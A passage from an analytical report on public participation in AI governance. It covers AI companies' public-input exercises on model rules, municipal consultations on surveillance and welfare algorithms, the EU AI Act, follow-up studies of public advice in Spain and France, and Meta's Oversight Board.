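| The options | Mostly participants, after moderation | OpenAI, though participants could add criteria | The organisers, in briefing material and a survey |
| How to combine the answers | The researchers | OpenAI | The organisers |
| Whether to use the result | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |

Participants had the most freedom in Anthropic's exercise, where they wrote most of the rules under consideration. Participants did not control the final decision in any of the three exercises.

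### Public input in the rules of 2026

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long constitution that explains the values and judgement it wants Claude to have. The company said it had asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments, but it did not present the document as the result of a public vote. Readers could trace the earlier principle on disability rights to the 2023 experiment, but they would find it hard to do this with a passage in the new constitution because it consists mainly of explanation.

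OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) attributes many changes in the Model Spec since its first version to public feedback, including feedback forms, published criticism and "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs". According to the article, anyone at OpenAI may propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. The public can comment but has no vote at either stage.

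OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency, in the version of 29 October 2026, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The company linked the revision to its own work on value alignment and said that it writes the Spec itself, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so earlier changes that came from the public may well have survived.

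OpenAI publishes dated versions of the Spec, so outsiders can see when a sentence changed, but not why. It has also released tests of how well its models follow the Spec. The tests partly fill the gap that *C3AI* identified, because a member of the public who wins a change to the text also needs to know whether the model follows it.

### How much influence participants usually have

The companies' exercises resemble most other attempts at participation in AI. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Fernando Delgado and colleagues reviewed about 80 research papers and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners. They placed projects on a scale that starts with consulting people and moves up to including them, collaborating with them, and finally letting them own the project. Most projects were near the consulting end, and participants rarely had a say in what to build or whether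 to build it.

*Going Public* (2023), by Lara Groves and colleagues, examines public participation in AI companies through 12 interviews with industry practitioners and other experts. The interviewees generally believed that participation would make AI better for society. But it was expensive, scattered among separate teams and hard to apply to general-purpose products with no particular community of users. Companies also had little incentive to be open about it. Groves and colleagues concluded that the resulting approach was piecemeal and gave participants no power over decisions.

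Eric Corbett and colleagues applied Arnstein's ladder to AI projects in *Power and Public Participation in AI* (2023). According to Ajmani and colleagues, Corbett's team found many projects in which researchers tried to "fix" participants' opinions rather than engage with them. This is close to the rung Arnstein called therapy, where officials treat residents as the problem.

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) presents an atlas of 131 participatory AI projects, 95 of which came from an earlier review. It classes 39 projects as led by communities and only six as public consultation. The field appears much more democratic here than in Delgado's findings, probably in large part because the atlas includes a project only if public documents describe a way for people to influence decisions. This rule excludes much ordinary consultation and user testing.

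The atlas also records the stages at which people took part. A project can count towards several stages.

| Stage | Projects, out of 131 |
|---|---|
| Defining the problem | 85 |
| Governance | 72 |
| Evaluation | 57 |
| Data collection | 37 |
| Deployment | 33 |
| Design | 24 |
| Model training | 16 |
| Model development | 9 |

Public influence on training is therefore rare even among projects selected for giving people influence, which makes Anthropic's experiment unusual. The figures don't represent the whole field. Mushkani searched mainly in English and German, and half the projects are in North America or Europe. He gave the evidence for 98 projects the top grade and marked 24 as borderline cases that needed further review.

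### The charge of participation-washing

Critics use the term "participation-washing" for consultation that makes an organisation look democratic while leaving its control intact. *Beyond the Façade* (van Geuns, 2025) argues that companies and governments collect criticism, turn it into harmless reports and cite the reports as proof that they listened. It criticises organisers for counting the people they consulted but not the decisions that changed. It calls for public oversight boards with a legal veto over AI applications, and for communities to have the power to halt systems that harm them.

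The essay does not measure how common the practice is, but parts of the criticism are consistent with the record. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced how many people took part, and both kept control of every final decision. A company can gain a reputation for openness from the announcement alone, even if the only change it later adopts is a clarification. Other critics cited in Mushkani's review add that participation can become unpaid or poorly rewarded labour that supplies data and legitimacy.

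The best reply is that consultation has improved rules that experts wrote. Anthropic's developers had drawn on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and other respected sources, yet a sample of ordinary Americans found a gap on disability, and the company filled it. Consultation can also show where no single rule will satisfy everyone. OpenAI's conflicting criteria support letting users choose between several defaults, a possibility the company has raised itself. Because both companies published their data, outsiders can check whether the organisers summarised the answers fairly, which they could not do with private focus groups.

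Some supporters also see consultation as a step towards shared decisions, but so far the evidence for this is weak. The methods improved between 2023 and 2026, but the companies kept the authority to approve the rules. Groves's interviews suggest that staff who want to go further lack the money and backing, which managers could provide if they chose.

A company could go further without giving up the final decision. Before a vote, it could promise to adopt every statement above an agreed level of support or publish its reasons for each refusal, and it could let participants check the final wording. The company would then have to respond, and the public could see which requests it had turned down. This would make participation-washing harder, though the company could still refuse everything it disliked.

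## How public agencies consult on their AI systems

Public agencies have a stronger duty to consult than companies do, because a parent under investigation by a county cannot opt out the way someone who dislikes a chatbot usually can. Many agencies also answer to an elected council that can refuse to fund a system, so residents who fail to persuade an agency can take their objections to the council.

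*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) compares what residents of Allegheny County (Pennsylvania), Detroit and Oakland said with what the agencies recorded. It draws on 22 documents, including contracts, ethical reviews, hearing records and ordinances.

### Allegheny County: professionals in place of families

In August 2016, Allegheny County began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. When someone calls the county's hotline to report a child at risk, the tool scores the family for the likelihood of maltreatment, and staff decide whether to investigate. The county had commissioned an ethical review and outside evaluations, and it presented the process as a model of responsible AI.

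The county's FAQ calls community engagement a priority and mentions six meetings about the project. But the outside stakeholders named in its process evaluation were caseworkers, managers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Pandey and Saxena found no document that recorded the families as participants.

At the community meetings, people discussed whether the tool would collect new data about families, and presenters explained that it used only records the county already had. In separate research by Anna Brown and colleagues, affected families had raised a more basic objection, that the tool treated poverty as a sign of danger. The official documents do not mention this objection. According to the ethical review, which was mostly about accuracy, it is hard to imagine an ethical case against using the most accurate instrument available.

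A 2022 study found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in the rate of investigation, and that staff reduced it to 9% by using their own judgement. Parents, unlike staff, cannot correct the scores they receive.

The official record may also miss some of the families' influence. Rhema Vaithianathan, lead author of the report on the tool's development, also co-wrote Brown's study, so at least one of the tool's developers knew about the families' objections. The county's documents cannot show whether that knowledge affected the tool.

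### Detroit: a hearing and a renewed contract

Detroit's police adopted facial recognition in 2017 under a contract that neither the public nor the city council had considered. By 2020 a coalition of civil rights groups was opposing the contract's renewal at council hearings. Tawana Petty, one of the organisers, told the council that Detroit was using a racially biased technology against Black residents while predominantly white cities were banning it. Councilmember James Tate replied that victims of crime wanted every available tool, and the council extended the contract.

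Pandey and Saxena argue that the council treated a claim about racism as a preference, which it could then outweigh with another. Tate's reply, as reported, did not address the claim of bias. But councillors may have understood Petty and still given more weight to crime victims. Detroit is good evidence that residents without a vote can lose to officials who have one, but weaker evidence that the city's way of recording objections caused the loss.

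In 2021 the council responded to the campaign with an ordinance that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the city adopts new surveillance technology. However, the police can bypass this procedure in "exigent circumstances", which they define themselves, if the council approves in closed session. Petty warned that repeated extensions could cancel out the policy.

After years of organising, Petty described herself as "beyond exhausted". Pandey and Saxena treat this exhaustion as a harm in itself, because people who keep speaking to an institution that never properly answers may stop believing that they can act. They want agencies to record a missing answer as a failure and correct it. One organiser's remark is weak evidence for a general theory of harm, but a duty to respond would be sensible even if the theory is wrong.

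### The legibility trap

Pandey and Saxena explain these cases with the "legibility trap". They take the idea of legibility from the political scientist James Scott, who described how states simplify people's lives into categories that officials can administer. The argument has three premises.

1. An agency can account only for what it has recorded.
2. It fixes the categories of the record before it consults anybody, for instance in a contract or a reporting template.
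3. The objections that would restrict the agency most do not fit those categories. Examples are a demand not to use the system at all, and testimony about a wider injustice of which the system is one part.

If all three are true, the strongest objections will be left out even if an agency consults sincerely and keeps detailed records. Friendlier meetings would not help, because the agency chose the categories before the meetings began.

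Suppose a city uses an AI system to score benefits claimants, and sorts residents' comments on it under "accuracy", "privacy" and "letters to claimants". A resident says that the city should not score poor people at all. An official files this comment under "accuracy", and the city states in its annual report that it has answered every comment on accuracy.

The first premise is the safest, although an official may remember and act on a comment that nobody wrote down. The second is true of only some consultations. In Anthropic's 2023 experiment, for example, participants wrote most of the statements themselves. The third premise is the most doubtful, because a form could easily include a box for "Do not use this system". An agency that leaves out the box may not want that answer, in which case the template results from the agency's control over the decision.

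The evidence also has limits. Pandey and Saxena picked the cases to show different versions of the problem, so the sample cannot show how common it is. All three cases come from American places with organised opposition. Documents do not capture informal influence, such as an official quietly dropping a feature after a difficult meeting. Coding the documents also required interpretation. Both researchers coded all of them and settled disagreements by discussion, but did not report how often they had agreed. Many of the disagreements concerned what was absent from a record, the category that matters most to the argument.

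They say they would be wrong if even one well-designed participatory process had made an agency truly accountable for a working AI system without any outside legal authority. They found no such case in the literature they reviewed.

### Oakland: a binding vote and an advisory commission

Pandey and Saxena think Oakland partly escaped the trap. After residents campaigned against a surveillance centre at the city's port, Oakland created a Privacy Advisory Commission of nine volunteers in 2016. The city adopted a surveillance law in 2018. The version in Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) gives different powers to the commission, the council and the courts.

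| Step | Who acts | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Report on a technology's likely impact and propose a policy for its use | City staff | Compulsory before the council votes |
| Recommend that the council adopt, modify or reject the policy | Privacy commission | Advisory, and staff may go to the council without it after 90 days |
| Approve or refuse the technology at a public meeting | City council | Binding on city staff |
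| Review the technology every year | Commission, then council | The commission advises, but the council can end the use |
| Sue over a violation | Any person | A court can order the city to comply |

Before approving a technology, the council must consider the commission's recommendation. It must also find that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposal will safeguard civil liberties, and that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would work as well. Staff therefore have to make a case for the technology. But the council itself judges that case, so a council that wants a system can probably find that it meets these requirements.

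Pandey and Saxena credit Oakland with four strengths: a power of refusal written into law beforehand, an outside body to review proposals, a burden of proof on the agency, and yearly checks. The power of refusal belongs to the elected council. Residents and the commission are still only consulted, though their guaranteed chance to advise the council is more than families had in Allegheny County.

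The ordinance also bans predictive policing software and most biometric surveillance, including face recognition. City staff cannot get around this ban by arguing that the benefits outweigh the costs. Anyone the city surveils in violation of the ordinance can claim damages of at least $1,000 or $100 for each day of the violation, whichever is greater.

### How Oakland's safeguards weakened

Oakland's law lets staff use unapproved technology if the police believe in good faith that an emergency threatens death or serious injury. Staff may also use it at events that attract 10,000 or more people, if they have reason to expect such an emergency. They must stop when the emergency or event ends, and report to the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission afterwards. The commission's minutes record a dispute over one police drone flight after it had ended. The chair said that the flight did not meet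 the standard and so violated the law, and another member pointed out that officers had been carrying out planned arrests.

The commission has also lacked information, staff and members. In a 2021 lawsuit, the non-profit Secure Justice contended that the police and the City Attorney's Office had withheld documents the commission had requested. The volunteer commissioners had no full-time staff to pursue those documents. Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2025) lists two of the nine seats as vacant. By July 2026 the commission had six members, according to Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026), and needed five present to do any business.

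In October 2025 the commission voted 4–2 against a $2.25 million plan to expand Oakland's licence-plate cameras. The cameras, made by Flock Safety, photograph passing cars, and software reads the plates so that police can search for a vehicle. The plan covered 290 plate readers, 40 new movable cameras and a connection to privately owned cameras. Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety* (2025) reports that members were concerned about data sharing and had doubts about the company.

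According to the Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, a council committee split 2–2 on the plan in November, but another committee sent it to the full council. On 16 December the council heard from 145 members of the public and approved the plan 7–1. Police said that data from the cameras had contributed to 98 arrests since July 2024.

The commission lost the vote but may still have influenced the terms. The council added safeguards against sharing data with other states and five independent audits over two years. Councilmember Rowena Brown opposed the plan in committee, then helped propose these changes and voted for it. The changes addressed the commission's concern about data sharing, but many residents had raised it too, so the commission's contribution is unclear.

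Eight months later, the city had not signed the contract. *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (interview, Oakland Review of Books, 2026) explains that the council only authorises city officials to sign. A council vote can therefore block a contract but does not guarantee that the city will sign one. The reason for the delay was unknown. The movable cameras had not arrived, while the existing plate readers kept running, possibly under an older agreement with the state highway patrol. The audits were a term of the new contract, so they had presumably not begun either.

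In June 2026 the commission reviewed the police's yearly report on the license plate readers, which had made about 638 million captures in 2025. All five members present found that the benefits outweighed the costs and that civil liberties were safe. The commission's July agenda included allegations that two intelligence-sharing networks had accessed Flock data in violation of state law. These allegations do not appear in the June minutes, so if they are true, the commission endorsed the system without discussing one of its most serious faults.

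### Amsterdam's welfare experiment

Amsterdam built a system much like the invented city's and took more care over it than most. The record of other Dutch authorities gave it good reason to be careful. In Rotterdam, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, an algorithm had ranked welfare recipients by factors that included their clothing and fluency in Dutch, and had targeted single mothers with migrant backgrounds. Amsterdam's Smart Check was meant to be a fair alternative. It helped staff decide which welfare applications needed further investigation and showed them which data had led to each result.

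Amsterdam spent three years developing a welfare AI model, during which it consulted experts, tested the model for bias and sought feedback from people the model would affect (Pulitzer Center, *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI*, 2025). *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, lists assessments of the model's effects on data protection and human rights.

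Amsterdam also asked its Participatieraad, or participation council, for advice. The city's research site, Openresearch.amsterdam, describes the council as a body of up to 15 citizens and representatives of interest groups. It could also give advice without being asked, but its role was advisory, and the city decided whether to test or use Smart Check.

The city tested Smart Check on real applications from April to August 2023. It had revised the model once, after early tests showed bias. Some biases remained in the live pilot, including one against women. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, these results led the city to scrap the system.

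Amsterdam shows that an agency can abandon a system after spending years on it. This does not refute the legibility trap, because the pilot's results ended the project and there is no sign that the participation council's advice did. The outcome even fits the theory in one respect, since the city had set out to test for bias, but a pilot could not settle whether a city should score welfare applicants at all. A simpler explanation is that the city set itself a standard, failed to meet it and acted honestly.

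Smart Check was supposed to reduce bias in the city's existing method, so stopping it did not make welfare checks fair. As of 2024, the city has also discontinued the participation council, so a future project would need another way to hear from benefit recipients.

### Cities that cancelled their cameras

Other Californian cities decided against the kind of cameras that Oakland kept. Mountain View is the clearest example of a disclosed record leading to a vote. An audit found that federal agencies had been able to access the city's camera data without the police department's knowledge, and officials then voted to end the Flock contract, according to a caption in Local News Matters' *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network* (2025). Richmond and Santa Cruz also shut down their Flock cameras in late 2025 over privacy breaches.

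Mountain View met most of the conditions for publicity to work. The finding was specific and easy to understand, and it reached people who could act on it by ending a contract. It probably also troubled officials who liked the cameras, since a police department that does not know who is using its data has lost control of it. In Detroit, Petty asked the council for much more, because the objection concerned the city's treatment of its Black majority.

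Politics also mattered. In September 2026 the council in Albany, a small city near Oakland, rejected a contract with Motorola that would have replaced its Flock cameras with a smaller number of new ones. *Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026) reports that the concerns were about privacy and surveillance, particularly around immigration. Many residents of these cities already feared that federal immigration agents would use the data, and proof of federal access confirmed that fear.

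Opponents of a system have a much easier task when it will stop unless somebody renews it. This helped opponents in Albany, where the Flock contract was due to end three days after the vote, so the council could end the use of the cameras by declining to buy new ones. In Oakland, by contrast, the existing cameras stayed on even without a signed contract.

After a city decides to remove surveillance cameras, it may still depend on the vendor to take them down. El Cerrito residents protested in August 2026 because Flock had not yet removed its equipment from the city (Bailey, 2026, *El Cerrito residents demand removal of Flock surveillance cameras past deadline*).

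Other local governments faced the same controversy and kept the cameras. Alameda County, which includes Oakland and Albany, voted 3–2 to extend its contract, according to KTVU's *Alameda County supervisors OK Flock extension* (2026). San Francisco tightened its rules in October 2026, but *SF Tightens Flock Camera Rules; Advocate Says It's ‘Performative’* (Sturm, 2026) notes that similar laws had already failed to prevent questionable searches. San Francisco's contract is up for renewal in February 2027, and many city leaders still support the cameras, according to KQED's *As Bay Area Cities Break Up With Flock, Pushback to Surveillance Mounts* (2026).

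These examples show that disclosed records can lead a council to stop using a system, but not how often this happens. They come from one politically liberal region, and a cancelled contract is more newsworthy than one that a city renews without debate.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Oakland's residents have a legal right to a review and a public vote, but the EU's AI Act gives affected people no comparable role in decisions about a system. *Participatory AI and the EU AI Act*, by Ullstein, Jarvers and colleagues, compares the act's binding articles with its non-binding recitals, the numbered explanations printed before the articles.

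A review of the EU AI Act's 180 recitals found 12 that describe some participation by people who use an AI system or are affected by it. Eight are about informing people. Five, including one of those eight, suggest consulting or involving them. The matching articles mostly leave out this suggestion.

| Subject | What the recital suggests | What the article contains |
|---|---|---|
| Managing risks | Developers should involve experts and outside stakeholders when relevant | Article 9 requires risk management but no participation |
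| Assessing effects on fundamental rights | Deployers could involve relevant stakeholders | Article 27 requires an assessment of risks to affected groups but no participation |
| Diversity in development | Developers should include diverse actors | Article 10 requires representative data |
| Testing in real conditions | People take part in the tests | Article 60 requires informed consent and protection for vulnerable people |
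| Codes of conduct | Stakeholders should participate | Article 95 encourages participation, but the codes are voluntary |

The binding duties are about information. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires that people be told when they are interacting with an AI system, Article 26 requires employers to tell workers about high-risk systems that will be used on them, and Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. Regulators can enforce these duties, but they cannot penalise an agency for ignoring a recital.

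If the invented city were in the EU, its benefits system would probably count as high-risk, and the office would have to assess the effects on claimants' rights. Its lawyers could write the assessment without meeting any claimants. Claimants could use Recital 96 to make a good argument for a meeting, but they would have no right to one.

Ullstein and colleagues also point out that consultation could help an agency do what the articles already require. Claimants may know about gaps in the city's records or foresee misuses that the city's engineers would miss. The study analysed the text of the law, so it does not show how many agencies will consult voluntarily. It also left out the consultations that EU bodies run on the rules themselves.

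The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, goes slightly further. An organisation that assesses a risky use of personal data must seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives, but only "where appropriate". Kaminski and Malgieri (2025), in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, find such soft and vague wording in many American and European laws. They attribute it to an alliance between community advocates, who want power over whether and how an agency uses a system, and supporters of risk management, who want information that will help the agency run it safely. A consultation can easily provide that information without giving community advocates any of the power they want.

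Kaminski and Malgieri propose giving affected groups a collective right to contest an AI system, under which a successful challenge could change the system's design or end its use. With this right, families in Allegheny County could have challenged the use of poverty as a sign of danger even though the county had never invited them to a meeting.

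## What becomes of public advice

Officials who ask the public for advice can adopt it, change it or drop it. Researchers have rarely followed proposals long enough to learn which happened, and the best studies come from local government and climate policy, not AI.

### Six hundred proposals in Spain

*Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2017) traced 611 proposals from 39 consultations that Spanish municipalities held between 2007 and 2011. Some of the consultations were participatory budgets, in which residents help decide how to spend a set sum. Others were strategic plans, citizens' advisory councils or one-off exercises. A typical consultation produced dozens of proposals, so the researchers took a random sample of up to 20 from each. In 2014 they used official documents and 162 interviews with officials, participants, politicians and others to establish what had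 become of the proposals.

A proposal counted as implemented only if the municipality had acted on it, so a promise was not enough. A proposal counted as modified if the municipality carried out only part of it or changed its substance. For example, residents asked for an activity on weekdays and got it only at weekends.

The researchers could reliably establish what happened to 555 proposals. Municipalities fully implemented 36% of them. They modified or partly implemented about half of the rest, and rejected or never carried out the others. Only three of the 39 consultations led to nothing, which is evidence against the common suspicion that authorities ignore public advice.

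Some kinds of proposal were much more likely than others to be fully implemented. The table gives the probabilities that Font and colleagues estimated with a statistical model.

| Favourable feature | Chance with it | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| Governing politicians and civil servants both fully support the proposal | 46% | 17% |
| The proposal is cheap | 49% | 24% |
| Outside funding is available | 49% | 31% |
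| The proposal fits existing policy and practice | 42% | 26% |
| The consultation had facilitators, outside experts and good information | 45% | 24% |
| The consultation was a participatory budget | 51% | 30% |

Support within the municipal government was the strongest predictor. The municipality's size, income and experience with public participation made no detectable difference. Participatory budgets probably did well because the authority had already set the money aside and residents often monitored the spending.

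Font and colleagues concluded that many of the successful proposals would probably have gone ahead without the consultation. Their figures make this plausible. Politicians and civil servants both fully supported 78% of the proposals, so at the rates in the table, about nine in ten fully implemented proposals had full support from both groups.

But that support may not always have come first, because residents may have persuaded some officials during the consultation. The researchers also did their interviews at least three years after the consultations, and officials may have wrongly remembered supporting whatever their municipality ended up doing. The overall success rate may also be too high, because the worst-run consultations left no records and so were not in the sample.

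### The French climate convention

In October 2019, 150 randomly chosen French citizens began work on a plan to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions to at least 40% below 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". President Emmanuel Macron had announced this Citizens' Convention for Climate after the Yellow Vest protests against a planned carbon tax rise and other measures. He promised to submit the citizens' proposals "without filter" to parliament, a referendum or the government.

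Nine months later the convention approved 149 proposals. Macron said he would support 146 of them (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022, *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy*). He rejected a 4% tax on company dividends, a lower speed limit on motorways and a change to the preamble of the constitution. Ministers, lobbyists and members of parliament then reworked many of the remaining proposals.

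Three counts of the result differ widely.

| Who counted | Adopted unchanged | Adopted in part or changed | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courant, June 2021 | 10% | 37% | 53% |
| Carbone 4 | 12% | 70% | 17% |
| Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025 | 20% | 51% | 29% |

The first count comes from Courant (2021), in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens’ Convention for Climate*. The consultancy Carbone 4 found that the government had kept 18 proposals "as is" and dropped 26, which leaves 105 that it took up in part. The most recent count is by Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025), in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate*.

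Timing explains some of the difference. Courant published his figures a month before parliament agreed on the climate law, while the 2025 study could include four more years of policy. But Courant found that the government had rejected 53% of the proposals and Carbone 4 found only 17%, and timing is unlikely to explain that gap, since their figures for unchanged proposals are nearly the same. They probably used different criteria to separate weakened proposals from rejected ones. If a ministry keeps a tenth of a proposal, one researcher may count it as weakened and another as rejected.

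A government's claims about what it has implemented can also be disputed. Réseau Action Climat's *Récapitulatif des 12 mesures de la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* lists 12 measures that the government considered partly or fully implemented, but that the network could not find in the 2021 budget bill, where it thought they belonged. For a proposal to promote compostable packaging, for example, the government cited as progress €80 million to help municipalities meet their duties on organic waste.

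All these counts also treat every proposal as equal. The convention's technical advisers put the cost of the whole package at about €6 billion a year. Four items made up two thirds of this: compulsory renovation of the least efficient homes, stricter fuel standards, railways and limits on air travel. A government could therefore adopt most of the proposals while avoiding most of the cost. The government estimated that its draft law would achieve between half and two thirds of the emissions target, but France's High Council on Climate suspected the true effect was smaller.

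In February 2021 the citizens gave the government's response an average grade of 3.3 out of 10. About 20 of the 96 people who graded it seem to have given zeros in protest, regardless of what had happened to each measure, but the average would have been low even without them. The same citizens rated the ability of citizens' assemblies to improve democratic life at 7.6 out of 10.

Averchenkova and colleagues think the convention had more effect than people generally assume. They found that the government preferred incentives to regulation and responded better to detailed recommendations. They also found that several proposals had not been part of the political debate before the convention met. This last finding is better evidence of influence than the government's adoption of 71% of the proposals in some form, because it bears on what would have happened without the convention.

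A referendum could have taken some of the choice away from the government, but the citizens voted against holding one on most of their measures. Macron planned a referendum on one constitutional change but failed to get the parliamentary support he needed. In Ireland, three referendums followed citizens' assemblies, and voters agreed with the assembly in two of them. CAST's *Using citizens' assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025) concludes that national climate assemblies appear to have had limited influence on policy so far, perhaps because governments struggle to fit the recommendations into their usual procedures.

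### Why an adoption rate does not measure power

Suppose the invented city consults two panels about its benefits system, and each makes 100 proposals. Each panel's counterfactual influence excludes the changes that the city would have made anyway.

| | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals adopted | 70 | 20 |
| Of these, changes the city would have made anyway | 65 | 2 |
| Changes the panel caused | 5 | 18 |
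| Counterfactual influence | 0.70 − 0.65 = 0.05 | 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18 |

The first panel has the higher adoption rate, but the second caused more than three times as many changes. The second panel could raise its rate without gaining any power. If it added 100 requests, 95 of which the city already planned to carry out, its adoption rate would rise from 20% to 57.5%, but it would still have caused only 18 changes.

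An organisation that wants to look responsive can ask about matters on which it expects to agree with the public, or accept mainly the requests that suit it. This makes it hard to interpret OpenAI's adoption of a clarification that fitted its existing rules. A low adoption rate is ambiguous too, since a panel may have asked for things that were illegal or unwise.

Neither the Spanish nor the French study had a comparison group to show what officials would have done without the advice. In Spain, the most informative cases may be the proposals that lacked full support in the town hall, because officials probably had the least reason to carry these out on their own initiative. Municipalities fully implemented about one in six of them.

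### The duty to respond

A duty to respond falls between consultation and binding control. A decision-maker under this duty may reject advice but must give reasons, usually in public and by a deadline.

A duty to respond could change decisions because somebody in the organisation has to read the proposal and work out a position on it. A published reason also gives critics something to check. If the city's benefits office refuses to raise its threshold from 70 to 90 because this would let through too much fraud, residents can ask how much fraud it found among claims that scored between 70 and 90. A public list of refusals would also show whether the office was accepting only the easy requests.

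Font and colleagues note that an authority may have sound reasons for rejecting a proposal, but that it is crucial to explain them publicly. The duty to explain is only as strong as the standard for an acceptable reason, since an authority can otherwise meet the deadline with a bland reply that explains nothing.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board issues both binding rulings and recommendations that Meta must answer, which allows a comparison of the two within one institution. Its members include academics, media veterans and civil society figures, and since 2020 they have reviewed how Meta moderates its platforms, including Facebook and Instagram. Meta must comply with the board's rulings on whether a post should come down or go back up. When the board recommends a change to the rules, Meta only has to reply publicly within 60 days, according to the Oversight Board's *2024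 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections*.

When the board overturns a decision that Meta would otherwise have kept, the board's influence over that post is close to 1. The board can also influence Meta before it rules. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* describes "summary" decisions, which cover posts on which Meta reversed its decision after the board had selected the case. These reversals fit the idea of anticipated reactions, though Meta may sometimes have noticed a mistake when it looked at the post again.

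The Oversight Board has used its binding power on AI-generated content. In the second half of 2025 it decided its first case about a celebrity endorsement faked with AI, according to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). In *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, it overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake of a local politician, because the video contained hate speech against refugees. In another 2026 case it overturned Meta's decision on a sexualised video that a user had reported as AI-generated.

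These rulings bind Meta on particular posts. They do not require a developer to change the model that produced a fake video, or Meta to improve the software that searches for such videos. The board can only recommend that Meta make broader changes.

### Counting Meta's responses

By the end of 2025, Meta had responded to 326 of the board's recommendations, according to Turner. The board's five-year report, as summarised in *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025), put the share that Meta had implemented at 75%. This figure probably includes partial implementation, because the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) groups full and partial implementation together when it describes the trend. Counting partial implementation too, the share was about 68% in the Spanish study and 71% in the latest French one. None of these figures measures how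 much would have been done without the recommendations.

Meta keeps its own count with different labels. Meta's appendix for the second half of 2025 sorts 89 recommendations by type and status.

| Type of recommendation | Complete | In progress | Long term | No further updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Policy | 6 | 34 | 3 | 0 |
| Enforcement | 7 | 13 | 9 | 1 |
| Total | 21 | 49 | 17 | 2 |

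Of these recommendations, 24% were complete. This is consistent with the board's 75%, because the appendix covers 89 of the 326 recommendations, presumably those that were still open or that Meta had recently closed. The two counts are also made differently, since Meta decides for itself when its work is complete, while the board looks for published evidence and runs its own checks. The board may count a half-finished recommendation as partly implemented while Meta still lists it as in progress.

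Meta had completed half of the transparency recommendations on this list but only 14% of those on policy. This resembles the Spanish pattern, in which authorities more readily accepted proposals that did not challenge their existing practice. But policy recommendations may also take longer to complete, or those on this list may be newer.

Measurements of what happened on the platforms are more informative than either set of labels. After the board's advice, Meta gave users more specific notices when it restricted their posts in response to government reports under local law. Turner reports that notification rates rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram over one year. The board's five-year report describes a 29% rise in Instagram posts containing an Iranian protest slogan after one of its decisions. Both are comparisons over time, so other causes may have contributed, which is particularly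 likely for the slogan because people use it more when there are more protests.

### What the board cannot make Meta do

In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech and announced that it would stop scanning its platforms for less severe violations. Meta's Oversight Board criticised the overhaul in April and made 17 recommendations, according to The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). Meta had to respond to the recommendations but did not have to restore the old rules. The board could still overrule Meta on individual posts, but the new rules applied to billions of others.

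Some of the same problems have come back. On 20 October 2026 the Oversight Board criticised Meta for wrongly acting against an Instagram account linked to the American "No Kings" protest movement and advertising accounts linked to President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva during Brazil's election campaign. It thought Meta's safeguards should have caught the first error and specialist reviewers should have seen the second case. IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026) notes that the board was returning to earlier concerns. Meta's moderators can make new mistakes even after a real reform, but a board entitled only to a response has few options when a problem recurs.

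The board's role has nevertheless grown. It used to concentrate on posts but has begun to review how Meta disables whole accounts. In June 2026 it found that one ban raised "serious questions" about due process, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026). It also agreed to advise Meta on bringing Community Notes, which lets users add context to posts, to more countries.

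Meta pays for all of the Oversight Board's work. In 2024 it promised at least $30 million a year for three years, and in May 2026 it added an undisclosed sum to keep the board running through 2028, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). The money goes into a trust, which gives the board some protection from pressure over a particular ruling but does not guarantee that Meta will pay again after 2028.

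The board has offered its model as "a framework for other platforms to follow", according to Geo News' *Facebook's 'supreme court' reflects on five years of mixed results*. An AI company that copied it would have to decide what the binding rulings covered. A chatbot's answers are mostly private and vary each time, so a ruling on one answer would achieve even less than a ruling on one post. Binding power over a written rule or a safeguard would matter more, but Meta has not given its board such power over the company's rules.

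### A ledger of who changed what

All these studies had to reconstruct the effect of public advice afterwards. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, February 2026) proposed a "participation ledger", a database of linked entries that would record the effect as it happened. In one example, a city uses an image generator to show residents how a public space might look, and the residents notice that the pictures leave out continuous paths for wheelchairs.

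1. **Contribution.** The ledger records the residents' concern, along with what they consented to and whether anybody paid them.
2. **Change.** The developers alter the system, perhaps by revising its prompts or training data, and link the change to the concern that prompted it.
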